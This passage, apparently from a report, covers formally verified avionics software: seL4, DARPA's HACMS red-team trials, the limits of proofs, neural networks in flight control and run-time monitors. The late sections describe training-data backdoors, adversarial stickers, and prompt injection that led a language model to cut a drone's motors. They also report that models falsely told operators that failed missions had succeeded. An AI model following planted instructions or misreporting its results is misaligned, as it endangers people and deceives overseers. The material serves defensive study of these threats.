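The engineers must also prove that the program's code can do only what the model allows, a relation called refinement. Suppose the camera owns blocks 0 to 7, but a programmer writes "block ≤ 8" where the check should be "block < 8". The code would then let the camera write to block 8, which the model forbids, so the attempted proof would fail at that comparison.

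### The seL4 kernel

In 2009 an Australian research group completed the first proof of this kind for the code of a whole operating-system kernel, seL4. It is a microkernel, so it contains only the few functions that need full control of the hardware. It has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 20 million in Linux. Networking, file storage and most device drivers run on top of it as ordinary programs, each confined to its own memory.

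The group and its successors have proved several properties:

- **Functional correctness:** the C code does only what its specification allows. This excludes many common programming errors that attackers exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.
- **Authority confinement:** no program ever gains more permissions than the system's access policy predicts. This corresponds to the "share" step in the example.
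- **Integrity:** no program can change data unless the policy lets it, which corresponds to the "write" step.
- **Confidentiality:** no program can learn another's data without permission, except through timing.
- **Availability:** no program can stop another from using the resources it is entitled to.

The last four hold only if engineers have configured the system correctly.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the seL4 kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C, took two person-years to design and write and 18 to prove. An unproved kernel of similar size took six person-years. Using a general cost formula, they estimate that taking seL4 through the strictest level of a conventional security certification would have needed more than 45.9 person-years. They created seL4, so they have an interest in the comparison.

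seL4 was proved at a rate of about 480 lines per person-year. At that rate, proving the 87,000 lines that ran on the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter would take about 180 person-years. DARPA's programme was mostly an attempt to avoid that work by proving a small part of the software and confining the rest.

### What DARPA's attackers could do at the start

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS, ran from August 2012 to April 2017. Its aircraft project cost $18 million, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. The project's researchers developed their methods on a hobby quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots.

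A red team first attacked both aircraft while they still ran their original software. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. It broke into the Little Bird helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory problems involving other companies' software. Klein and colleagues write that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

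*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a threat model in which attackers knew everything about the system, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and concentrated on remote attacks because these can hit many vehicles at once. The red team had six weeks for each of its first three assessments. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the team's members also sat in on design meetings.

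In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues based their requirements on two further assumptions. The first is that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, because a military operator might have a reason to destroy it. The second is that nobody can prevent jamming, so no proof can guarantee that commands will arrive. They therefore required the aircraft to execute only well-formed commands from its ground station and to follow its lost-link procedure if the radio fails.

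### Rebuilding part of a helicopter

Each aircraft had two computers. The flight computer read the sensors and kept the aircraft stable, while the mission computer handled the radio, the route and the camera. A slightly simplified account in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers converted the Little Bird's mission computer in four steps:

1. They put the existing program, together with the Linux system it ran on, inside a virtual machine on top of seL4. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer. This step added no security by itself.
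2. They split the program between two virtual machines, one for the ground link and one for the camera, with a separate component for the network. Only narrow channels connected them.
3. They rewrote the ground link, cryptography and mission management to run directly on seL4. The camera and Wi-Fi software stayed on Linux.
4. They assessed the whole system from the quality of each part and the strength of the boundaries between the parts.

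In the quadcopter's version, one small component holds the cryptographic keys and is the only route from the radio or the camera to the flight computer. Attackers who take over the whole Linux system, which is far larger, still can't read the keys or send a flight command. They can send false pictures and messages, so the trusted software has to check whatever comes from the camera.

Much of the software on the two aircraft had weaker guarantees than seL4, or none. Programmers wrote the new parts in Ivory, a language designed to exclude memory errors, though an Ivory program can still calculate the wrong answer. The Little Bird's flight computer kept a commercial operating system, VxWorks, that nobody had proved correct. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. The network component was ordinary C code, and most of the tool that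 assembled the final software was also unproved. On the quadcopter, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

### Three more rounds of attacks

The programme had three phases of 18 months, and the red team returned after each one.

| Round | Target | Where the attackers started | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Both aircraft with their original software | Outside the aircraft | Full control of both |
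| Phase 1 | Quadcopter with rebuilt flight and radio software | Outside | No break-in |
| Phase 2 | Both aircraft, with seL4 on the mission computer | Outside, then inside the camera's Linux system with full administrator rights | No break-in from outside and no escape from the camera system |
| Phase 3 | Little Bird with more rebuilt software and a geofence | An infected USB device, and hidden malware in the camera software | Neither attack affected safe flight |

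In the first phase, the researchers proved that the quadcopter's software was free of memory errors and would drop any message that was malformed or lacked authentication. They also proved that every valid command that reached the aircraft would eventually reach the motor controller. In the second phase, the red team attacked the quadcopter in flight from its own camera system. The camera software failed completely, but the quadcopter kept flying.

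The geofence in the third phase ran as a separate monitor that overrode other software if the aircraft was about to leave its permitted area. On the Little Bird, the researchers proved the monitor's code correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. The camera malware failed to reroute the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace.

In February 2017 the Little Bird took off from a Boeing facility in Mesa, Arizona, and flew itself around nearby hills while both of these attacks ran on board. DARPA says two test pilots were aboard, while Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, who did not touch the controls. Cofer and colleagues say the safety pilot on such flights could switch off the automation. The people on board therefore still had final authority, and the flight did not test a system designed to exclude them.

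DARPA then let outsiders try to hack the quadcopter at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas in August 2021. None of them took it over, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. They could break into the camera software but could not get from there to the command link. DARPA had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, as safety rules required. The article doesn't give the number of people who tried or how long they spent, so the trial adds only a little to the earlier tests.

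### How strong is this evidence?

The result is stronger evidence than an ordinary failed attack because the same programme had also tested its attackers before the conversion, when skilled people with the source code broke in within an hour. After the conversion, they found nothing in six weeks. They had also been given access to the camera system, so missing a way into it cannot explain their failure.

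It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter accepted commands without authentication, and the original Little Bird ran its whole mission program as one piece. Adding authentication and dividing the software would have helped even without proofs. Design also accounts for the benefit in a study Heiser cites, which found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of known critical attacks on Linux and made another 55% less than critical. To separate the effects of design and proof, HACMS would have needed a second helicopter with the same software layout but an unproved kernel, which it did not build.

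DARPA's descriptions overstate what proof can guarantee. *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, a 2025 DARPA paper promoting these methods, states that a proof that software does what it should and nothing else "implies someone cannot hack it". The red team's final report was more careful and called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack". Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they had not proved the whole system secure. They had proved properties of the kernel, its configuration and some of the communication code, and connected these to the aircraft's security by informal argument.

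Better attack tools can make a red team's report outdated, because an attack that failed last year may now succeed, but they cannot produce an execution that a correct proof rules out. As the tools improve, attackers will therefore concentrate on unproved code and on the proof's assumptions. Testing those assumptions is probably the most useful job for a red team examining a partly proved system.

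### How a proved system could still do harm

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the kernel's proofs apply. The drone from the example can show what happens when one of them is false, even though every step of the proof is valid.

The proofs assume that the processor works as the formal model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. The researchers who attacked Tesla's Autopilot computer violated that kind of assumption by briefly lowering the voltage. A similar disturbance could make the drone's processor skip the kernel's permission check and allow the camera's write. A stray cosmic ray could also change the table of permissions.

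Some devices can write to memory directly, without going through the processor. An attacker who controlled one, such as a camera interface, could overwrite flight-control memory without involving the kernel. Many computers have a unit that limits which memory each device can reach, but engineers must set it up correctly. Without that protection, the software that drives the device needs its own proof.

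The proof about seL4's C code assumes that the compiler correctly translates that code into instructions for the processor. A faulty or malicious compiler could leave out the permission check. Later work has reduced this assumption more than any other. On some processor types, automatic tools now prove that seL4's machine code matches its C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The other approach is to prove the compiler itself correct, as Xavier Leroy did with CompCert. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers after feeding them randomly generated programs. Some were in CompCert, but only in its unproved first stage and its model of the hardware. Tests using six years of processor time found no wrong code from the part Leroy had proved, according to Fisher and colleagues. Developers later fixed the first stage and proved it correct.

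**Startup code.** The proof in the example starts from a table that gives the camera no permission for flight-control memory. If the startup code fills in the table wrongly, the proof's conclusion no longer follows. Secure boot would not help, because it checks only that the code is the approved version. The current seL4 proof leaves out about 1,200 lines of startup code and, on Arm chips, some 340 lines of low-level processor instructions. The developers proved that an earlier version of the startup code matches a detailed specification, but they have not connected that proof to the main one.

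Configuration can go wrong in the same way. A system like the quadcopter's has tens of thousands of kernel objects and permissions. Software can generate these from a simple diagram of the system's parts and the channels between them, and the seL4 developers want to prove that the result always matches the diagram. When Heiser revised the white paper in January 2025, those proofs were still incomplete for the tool he recommends.

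A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains how one program can use the cache to spy on another. The spy fills the cache, lets the other program run, then times its own reads. A slow read means the other program has used that part of the cache. If the other program's cache use depends on a secret key, a camera program spying this way could gradually work out the key without reading any forbidden memory. An accomplice with a radio could then use the key to sign valid flight commands.

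The kernel's confidentiality proof does not cover such leaks, which Heiser calls a major unsolved research problem. Researchers have designed "time protection", in which the kernel also keeps programs from affecting each other's timing, and Sison's group in Sydney is working out how to include it in the proofs.

A proof compares software with its written requirements, so it cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong or missing. A proof of Boeing's MCAS software, for example, would have confirmed that it met its faulty requirements. The HACMS proof shows that each valid command "eventually" reaches the motors but sets no deadline, so it would hold even if a command to climb arrived too late to prevent a crash. Engineers can reduce the risk of such errors by proving that the specification has simpler properties, such as integrity, whose statements are short enough for people to check.

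The Little Bird's geofence correctly decides whether a given position is inside the permitted area, but the proof does not show that the position is genuine, so a spoofed signal could still lead the helicopter outside the area. Nor does the proof show that a command came from an authorised user rather than someone with a stolen key. Cofer and colleagues say there is no straightforward remedy once an attacker has an authorised user's identity. No advance in proof technique can remove the assumption that the inputs are genuine.

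If engineers are 99% sure of each of these six assumptions, and the assumptions are independent, the chance that at least one is false is about 6%. A proof therefore cannot by itself support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, though it can reduce the number of things engineers have to check in other ways.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Reusing seL4 takes much less work than proving it did. Klein and colleagues estimate that a new system that fits their method needs person-weeks of proof work instead of person-years. DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving military trucks. According to the seL4 Foundation, the developers finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in 2026, so all the main isolation proofs now cover those processors.

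A newer DARPA programme, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary product engineers use these methods. A team led by the avionics company Collins Aerospace ran its existing software for coordinating several drones, unchanged, in a virtual machine on seL4. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that this setup completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included real aircraft hardware. The setup is roughly equivalent to the first step of the Little Bird's conversion, and much of the security benefit comes from the later steps.

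Aerospace companies are still slow to adopt formal methods. Darren Cofer, who led the HACMS aircraft work and now leads the Collins team, told a workshop in July 2026 that large technology companies use formal methods at scale but defence and aerospace companies still face barriers (CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026)). DARPA's 2025 paper lists several barriers: few engineers have the necessary expertise, training is slow, and the tools are less polished than ordinary ones and need more work at the start.

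Regulators put little pressure on manufacturers to use formal verification. A supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C lets manufacturers use proofs as evidence but does not require them. The organisers of a 2026 panel on certification, who promote formal verification, complained of continued resistance in certification schemes and public policy to making it compulsory (seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026)). A regulator might reasonably hesitate to demand proofs that few of its staff can assess.

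### When AI writes the proof

Labour has been the largest cost of formal verification, and AI models are quickly reducing it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, an April 2026 essay by a compiler researcher, reports that an AI model took about 96 hours, with little human help, to produce a 7,800-line proof about a compiler. The researcher had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand.

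Kernel proofs have been harder for AI. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses a seL4 theorem that people prove in three steps to illustrate why models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 struggled with proofs about real systems. Better models have appeared since the paper came out in March, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

A wrong proof from an AI model does little harm, because the proof assistant rejects it. Proof is therefore a safer task to give a model than programming, where a plausible mistake may pass every test. A reviewer still has to confirm that the model has not added an assumption or marked a difficult step as "to be proved later", which most proof assistants allow, but software can search for both.

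Reducing the work of proof could also make updates easier. The seL4 developers accept a change to the main version of the kernel only if the proofs still pass or somebody repairs them. If AI can repair a proof overnight, developers could release an urgent security fix with updated proofs of all the same properties. Regulators would still have to decide whether to accept those proofs in place of repeated tests.

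Deciding what to prove is the harder job. *BODHI* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which 12 AI models wrote specifications for parts of an operating-system kernel, and the best model got 55.1% of the 245 tasks right on its first attempt. *SpecAgent* (2026), a newer tool, generates specifications for C programs for an average of about $0.62 in model fees, whereas people had taken five months to specify and prove one program that reads security certificates. The comparison is loose, since an average over many programs may be a poor guide to the most difficult one.

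A specification can be true and provable but still useless if it omits the requirement it was meant to express. Suppose a takeover system must return control within one second after a pilot presses "cancel". An AI model might write the specification as "Whenever the system is off, the pilot has control." The code satisfies this and the proof assistant accepts the proof, but the specification omits the cancel button, so the proof doesn't show that pressing it returns control. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the general point that AI has reduced the work of producing proofs but has not, by itself, reduced the work needed to trust them.

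Someone who knows the aircraft therefore has to read the specification. Collins Aerospace (2026) proposes using language models to write higher-level descriptions that people can inspect more easily than code. Engineers can also test a specification by deliberately breaking the program. If they delete the code that handles the cancel button and the proof still passes, the specification does not cover cancellation.

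The reviewer should work from the original requirement, not from the model's explanation of what it wrote. If one model writes both the program and the specification, both can contain the same mistake, as separately written programs can, and the proof will show only that the two match.

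## What changes when the controller contains machine learning?

Collins Aerospace has replaced one conventional avionics calculation with a small neural network. The function, called Recommended Cruise Level, suggests an efficient altitude, and the pilots decide whether to use it. A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through several layers to produce an answer. The weights are set by a training program rather than by engineers. The program runs many examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them.

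Using machine learning in the controller weakens most of the evidence that regulators rely on for ordinary software. It also limits formal verification, because a proof needs a precisely stated property and nobody has formally defined "this picture shows a runway".

### Evidence without line-by-line requirements

Under DO-178C, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it, but a requirement such as "detect the runway in rain" does not correspond to any particular weight or group of weights. Structural coverage is also uninformative for a neural network. The takeover decision described earlier needed four tests, but every input to a network passes through all its layers, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. This is true even of a network with random weights.

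European regulators want "learning assurance", which means evidence about the data, the training and the trained network's performance. Developers must test the network on data kept out of training, show how well it performs under small disturbances, and quantify how well it should handle new inputs. They must also record how they produced each version. Training usually happens on powerful computers, so developers must check that the network behaves the same way on the smaller computer in the aircraft.

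Testing has the same statistical limits as before. If a runway detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test images, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. At ten images a second, an error rate that high could still mean a mistake about every six minutes.

Even that figure holds only for images like those in the test. Developers therefore have to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is supposed to work, such as weather, lighting and runway types. EASA requires this definition but gives developers no further guidance on it, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method.

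### Protecting the training data and the weights

An attacker who can alter the training data can change the controller's behaviour without touching its code. In 2017, researchers at New York University added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker on them to a road-sign recogniser's training data and labelled them as speed limits. The trained recogniser worked normally, except that it reported a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. Ordinary tests would miss such a backdoor because the test pictures don't contain the sticker.

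An attacker may need to alter only a little of the training data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

The trained weights need the same protection as a program. Secure updates can protect them if the signature covers the weights file as well as the code that uses it. But if somebody planted a backdoor by poisoning the data before training, the manufacturer will sign weights that already contain it.

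EASA (2026) tells other aviation authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" and suggests asking applicants how they protected their datasets. A developer could store a hash of the approved dataset, record who changed each label, and have a separate team repeat the training from the archived copy. Some tools look for backdoors. Neural Cleanse, which Ghazanfari and colleagues list, searches for a small pattern that makes the network give the same answer whatever else is in the picture. This kind of search can miss a backdoor with a more complicated trigger.

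For now, EASA would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. This restriction also helps security, because an attacker cannot retrain the controller by feeding it misleading examples in flight, and a signature on its fixed weights stays valid.

Keeping the weights secret also has some value, because an attacker with a copy can test thousands of altered images on a computer before trying one at the roadside.

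### Stickers that mislead an untampered network

A network can also fail when nobody has touched its data, weights or sensors. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A network they had trained themselves classified the sign as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. They could study that network while designing the stickers.

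In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang, Takami Sato and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. The attacks either hide a real sign or make the car detect one that isn't there. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not transfer to other functions or systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the earlier research suggested.

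One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. Suppose a car takes 30 pictures as it approaches a stop sign, and stickers fool the network in 84.8% of them. If the errors are independent and one correct reading is enough, the chance of hiding the sign in all 30 is 0.848³⁰, or about 0.7%. But the same memory helps an attacker who wants to create a false sign, because one false detection is enough. With a 10% chance of success per picture, the attacker has a 96% chance of at least one false detection over the same 30 pictures.

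Unlike the false lidar and radar signals described earlier, these attacks leave the camera's image accurate but make the network misinterpret it. A lidar that recognises its own pulses therefore does not protect against a sticker. Comparing sensors can still help when the attack hides a solid object, because a pattern that stops a camera system from recognising an aircraft does not remove the aircraft's lidar echo. It helps less with speed limit signs, because lidar measures a sign's shape better than its wording. A stored map of speed limits would be a better check.

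Another defence, PatchCleanser, covers one part of the picture at a time and checks whether the network's answer changes. If the mask is large enough, at least one of the masked pictures will have the whole sticker hidden. Chong Xiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that this method guaranteed the right answer for 62% of pictures in a standard collection, against any square sticker covering 2% of the picture. An attacker can use a larger sticker, which that guarantee doesn't cover, and 62% is far too low for landing an aircraft.

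### A simple monitor beneath a complex controller

If engineers can't show that a learned controller is always right, they can try to limit the harm it does when it is wrong. Run-time assurance puts a simple, conventional monitor between the controller and the aircraft. An aviation standard, ASTM F3269, describes the practice, and the geofence on DARPA's helicopter worked in a similar way. For a learned controller that must not descend below a set height, the sequence is:

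1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as lowering the nose.
2. The monitor reads the height and descent rate from its own sensors and calculates whether the aircraft could still level off above the floor.
3. If it could, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If the margin has run out, the monitor disconnects the learned controller and a verified backup controller levels off and climbs.
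5. The learned controller gets control back only when the aircraft has regained a comfortable margin, or when a person allows it.

Suppose the floor is 500 feet above the ground, the height measurement may be wrong by 50 feet, and the monitor and backup take one second to react. The backup can then slow the descent by 8 feet per second every second, about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. With descent rate *v*, reaction time *t* and recovery acceleration *a*, the monitor must switch at:

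floor + measurement error + *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 2,000 feet per minute, the aircraft descends about 33 feet each second. It loses 33 feet during the reaction and another 69 feet while levelling off, so the monitor must act at 653 feet.

| Descent rate | Height lost while levelling off | Switching height, 1-second reaction | Switching height, 3-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft/min | 4 ft | 563 ft | 579 ft |
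| 2,000 ft/min | 69 ft | 653 ft | 719 ft |
| 6,000 ft/min | 625 ft | 1,275 ft | 1,475 ft |

A monitor with a fixed trigger at 653 feet would act too late for the steepest descent. The formula also slightly underestimates the height needed, because it assumes the descent rate stays constant during the reaction. If the learned controller were still increasing the descent rate by 8 feet per second every second, the middle case would need about 694 feet instead of 653.

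The same limit applies whether a fault, a sticker or a backdoor caused the descent. But the calculation depends completely on the measured height. If an attacker makes the reading 800 feet too high, the monitor will wait until it falls to 653 feet, when the aircraft would be 147 feet below the ground. If the reading is too low, the monitor will take over from the controller even though nothing is wrong with the aircraft. As with terrain warnings, GPS spoofing would not affect a monitor that used a radio altimeter.

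Landing creates another weakness, because an aircraft has to go below 500 feet to reach a runway. If the monitor relies on the learned controller to signal a landing, the controller can switch off its own supervision. The monitor needs independent evidence, such as the aircraft's position on the approach to a runway in a stored map, but an attacker can tamper with that evidence too.

A monitor that can take control is a small takeover system, so it needs signed software, its own protected memory and a settled rule for who can overrule it. The backup controller it switches to must also be able to fly the recovery. A climb command will not save an aircraft that is already flying too slowly to climb, so a real monitor must check speed as well as height.

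### A language model as an untrusted commander

A language model can turn an ordinary request, such as "find the nearest hospital and fly there", into a series of drone commands. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server built to let a model do this, on the assumption that the model is untrustworthy. The model runs on the ground and chooses from 98 commands and queries. The server checks each choice before passing it to the drone's autopilot, which keeps the drone stable and has its own emergency functions.

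The server checks who is connected and what they may do, the drone's current state, how often commands arrive, and limits on height, speed and position. It also compares every destination with its own geofence. If any check fails, the server blocks the command. The checks typically add about a tenth of a millisecond.

The main tests used 11 models and two widely used autopilots in simulation. In 110 trials, the model received instructions to fly a drone to a point 50 km away, outside the geofence. The models declined in 48 trials and the server rejected the command in the other 62, so no drone left the permitted area. With an older server that had no geofence, drones left the permitted area in 9 of 30 trials.

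Dangerous commands, such as cutting the motors, also need confirmation. The server sends the model a warning with a one-time code, and the model must repeat the command with that code. This stops accidental and forged commands, but it failed against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The hidden instructions were to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. One model, Grok 4.20 with its reasoning mode off, returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, though the simulated drone was on the ground and disarmed. With reasoning on, it refused every time. The server blocked the climb whenever a model tried it.

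An authenticated radio link does not stop an attacker from planting instructions in data the model reads. Suppose an operator sends a genuine request to fly to a hospital, and the model looks up the address on a map service where an attacker has added "cut the motors now" to the hospital's description. The model receives both the request and the description as text, and nothing in its design reliably separates instructions from information. If it follows the planted instruction, it sends the motor command through its own authorised session. Authentication checks which machine sent the command, not where the instruction came from, so every signature, counter and timestamp is valid.

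Ramos Silva and Burke propose securing the confirmation by sending it through a channel that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button for the operator, but they have not built it. Another approach is to have the model plan the flight before it reads any outside text. A map entry could then supply the hospital's coordinates but could not add a new command to the plan. False coordinates would still send the drone to the wrong place, though not outside the geofence.

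The models also showed ordinary weaknesses in the tests. When asked to hover for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that time in only 26 of 110 trials. A typical step took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, but there was no upper limit on how long a step could take, so no switching height would be high enough if the altitude monitor's reaction depended on such a model. In 62 of the 124 failed trials, the model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded, so a supervisor needs the drone's own flight records.

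Real flights were much more limited. The models flew two small quadcopters inside netted cages, below 3 metres and at no more than 2 metres per second, while a safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors. Twenty-five of the 27 scored flights passed.

These results support keeping the limits outside the model, but they don't show that this server is secure. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote all the tests themselves and found defects in their own safety checks along the way. They also assumed that the position data was correct and the server uncompromised. The geofence has no vertical dimension, and another program can bypass the server by sending commands directly to the drone.

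The server mostly refuses bad commands instead of flying the recovery that ASTM F3269 calls for. This suits a quadcopter, which can hover while it waits for a better command, but not an aeroplane, which cannot hover.

A simple script handled fixed tasks better than any model. It passed every routine and safety mission it flew on one autopilot, and did the same on the other after Ramos Silva and Burke fixed faults in their server. The language models were useful for open-ended tasks such as the hospital search, which they completed in 37 of 51 trials.

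### What regulators will approve in late 2026

Aviation has no published standard for assuring machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing one together, as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 they were aiming for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The standard is still a draft, and the target is now 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

The first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which developers train the network on examples with known answers, and only networks that don't change in service. It will apply to design assurance levels C and D. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, which would apply to a takeover system that could crash an aircraft. A separate EUROCAE report on information security is also still a draft.

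EASA has gone further in describing what it wants, but its rules are also unfinished. It sorts AI systems into those that assist people (Level 1), those that work with people (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3). Its November 2025 proposal covers the first two levels and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

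In June, EASA (2026) also released non-binding draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations with no person present. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, it would allow a general-purpose language model only up to level D, in a role where it could cause no more than a slight reduction in safety. Level 3 includes systems whose decisions people cannot override, so a learned version of Boeing's uninterruptible autopilot would fall under Level 3.

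The FAA approves applications case by case. Its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* favours starting with narrow, less critical uses and networks that no longer learn. The agency agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed for Recommended Cruise Level, at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the FAA worries the joint standard concentrates on the development process and includes too little about testing the finished network. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the two agencies promised to harmonise approvals for advanced technologies and speed up flight-deck automation. This does not settle which evidence both will accept.

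### Is the evidence good enough for bounded tasks?

Supporters of approval can point to the cruise-level network, which replaces an existing calculation. Engineers can compare the two on as many inputs as they like. A poor suggestion wastes fuel but leaves the pilots in control. The weights are fixed once training ends, so engineers can test the network like any other component. AIA, the US aerospace industry association, argues that current certification largely suits such networks.

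Some researchers think approval could extend to critical functions. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* sets out how a manufacturer might justify using a neural network at level A. Its method replaces a fixed list of objectives with an argument that the system does what its designers intended and that any other behaviour is harmless. The argument depends on stated assumptions, and no regulator has approved an aircraft on that basis.

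Sceptics reply that the evidence that is hardest to obtain is still missing. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report on work that ended in 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify learned flight control and collision avoidance with confidence. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that regulators should not give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It also objects that investigators and crews cannot follow the reasoning of a "black box". Good results on ordinary images are also weak evidence of how a system will handle an image designed to cause a mistake.

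Run-time assurance partly answers this objection, but only where a simple monitor can recognise danger. Height above the ground and distance from a boundary are easy to check if the sensor readings are correct. It is harder to check whether a camera system has identified the right runway, or whether the pilot is confused, unconscious or hostile, because the monitor would have to make the same difficult judgment as the network it supervises. The case for approving learned controllers is therefore good for advice that pilots can ignore and for manoeuvres within a verified limit, but still weak for deciding when to take control from the crew.
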